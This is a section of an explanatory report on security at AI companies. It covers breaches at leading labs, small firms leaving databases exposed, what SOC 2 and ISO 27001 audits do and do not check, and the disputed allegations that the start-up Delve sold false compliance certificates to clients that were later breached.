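The leading labs have added protections. OpenAI restricted access to sensitive projects in 2025, and in 2026 it raised its top bounty and moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Small companies often lack the staff to do anything similar. In the Cybernews ranking, companies with ten employees or fewer averaged 56 for trustworthiness, against 82 for those with more than 5,000, though this may be partly because large companies have more people to write policies.

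AI companies have added protections, but the number of known failures has not fallen. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code a year after the company had tightened its controls, and Anthropic exposed its own material twice in one week in March 2026. Attackers have also improved. A new Claude model built the exploit for OpenAI's forum in hours, so a lab could be easier to break into than it was in 2023 even if its defenses are much better.

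The labs may also protect some things better than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections, warns that a company can have strong security for its products and weak security for its trade secrets. An outside scan of a lab's website would miss this difference. The paper reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research stolen, and that there are probably more.

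A high safety grade does not establish that a company keeps its files secure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first less than four months after the company's two exposures, but the index grades areas such as risk assessment and governance, not the protection of files.

Among small companies, the makers of Moltbook and Chat & Ask AI closed their databases within hours of a warning, while WotNot took more than two months. Most small companies never appear in the record, so it contains little evidence about whether they have improved since 2022. Showing that the labs have become more secure than small companies would require measuring the same companies in the same way over several years.

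### What a certificate checks

Customers who cannot inspect an AI company themselves often ask for a certificate. In the United States they most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitable on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its security risks as a whole.

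If a company states that it closes a departing employee's accounts within a day, the auditor for a Type 2 report might pick 25 people who left during the audit period and compare their last working day with the date their accounts closed. This check is useful because attackers often get in through old accounts.

But the company decides which of its systems the report covers, and the auditor usually checks samples. SOC 2 does not require the auditor to try to break in. An auditor who visited in March would not see a database that an engineer opened to the internet in April. A certificate therefore makes some kinds of carelessness less likely, but it does not show that a company is hard to breach. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and both have an interest in finishing quickly.

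### The dispute over Delve

Delve, an American start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software that promised to get companies through this process quickly. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they had met them all. DeepDelver also said the auditors were "certification mills" that approved whatever they received.

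Delve denied the accusations. According to Infinity Compliance, Karun Kaushik, a Delve founder, called the claims "falsified" and later said that Delve had "never signed an audit report", comparing its product to tax software. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard templates. In early April Delve said that someone posing as a customer had breached its systems, and it parted ways with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it. In late May Chio, who runs a company in Delve's market, still treated the accusations as unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026).

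If DeepDelver is right that reports contained identical test results, and that conclusions were written before an auditor had looked at anything, standard templates would not explain either, though they could explain why two reports describe a firewall in the same words.

Delve's clients included companies that attackers later breached. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve, according to TechNadu's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context.ai had also used Delve, and that Lovable, which also had a security incident, was no longer a customer.

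These three cases again lack a base rate for comparison. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, puts the number of companies with allegedly fake reports in the hundreds, and nobody has compared their breaches with those of companies that used other services. A genuine audit might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM, which came through a security scanner that many careful companies trusted. But LiteLLM had kept its publishing passwords where the scanner could read them. SOC 2 audits are meant to examine controls such as limits on access to passwords, so a thorough auditor would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

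LiteLLM said it would leave Delve and get certified again. The consequences may be worse for companies that passed a bad certificate on to their own customers because, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), they may be legally liable. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report can at least read which systems and dates it covers, what exceptions the auditor noted and who the auditor was.
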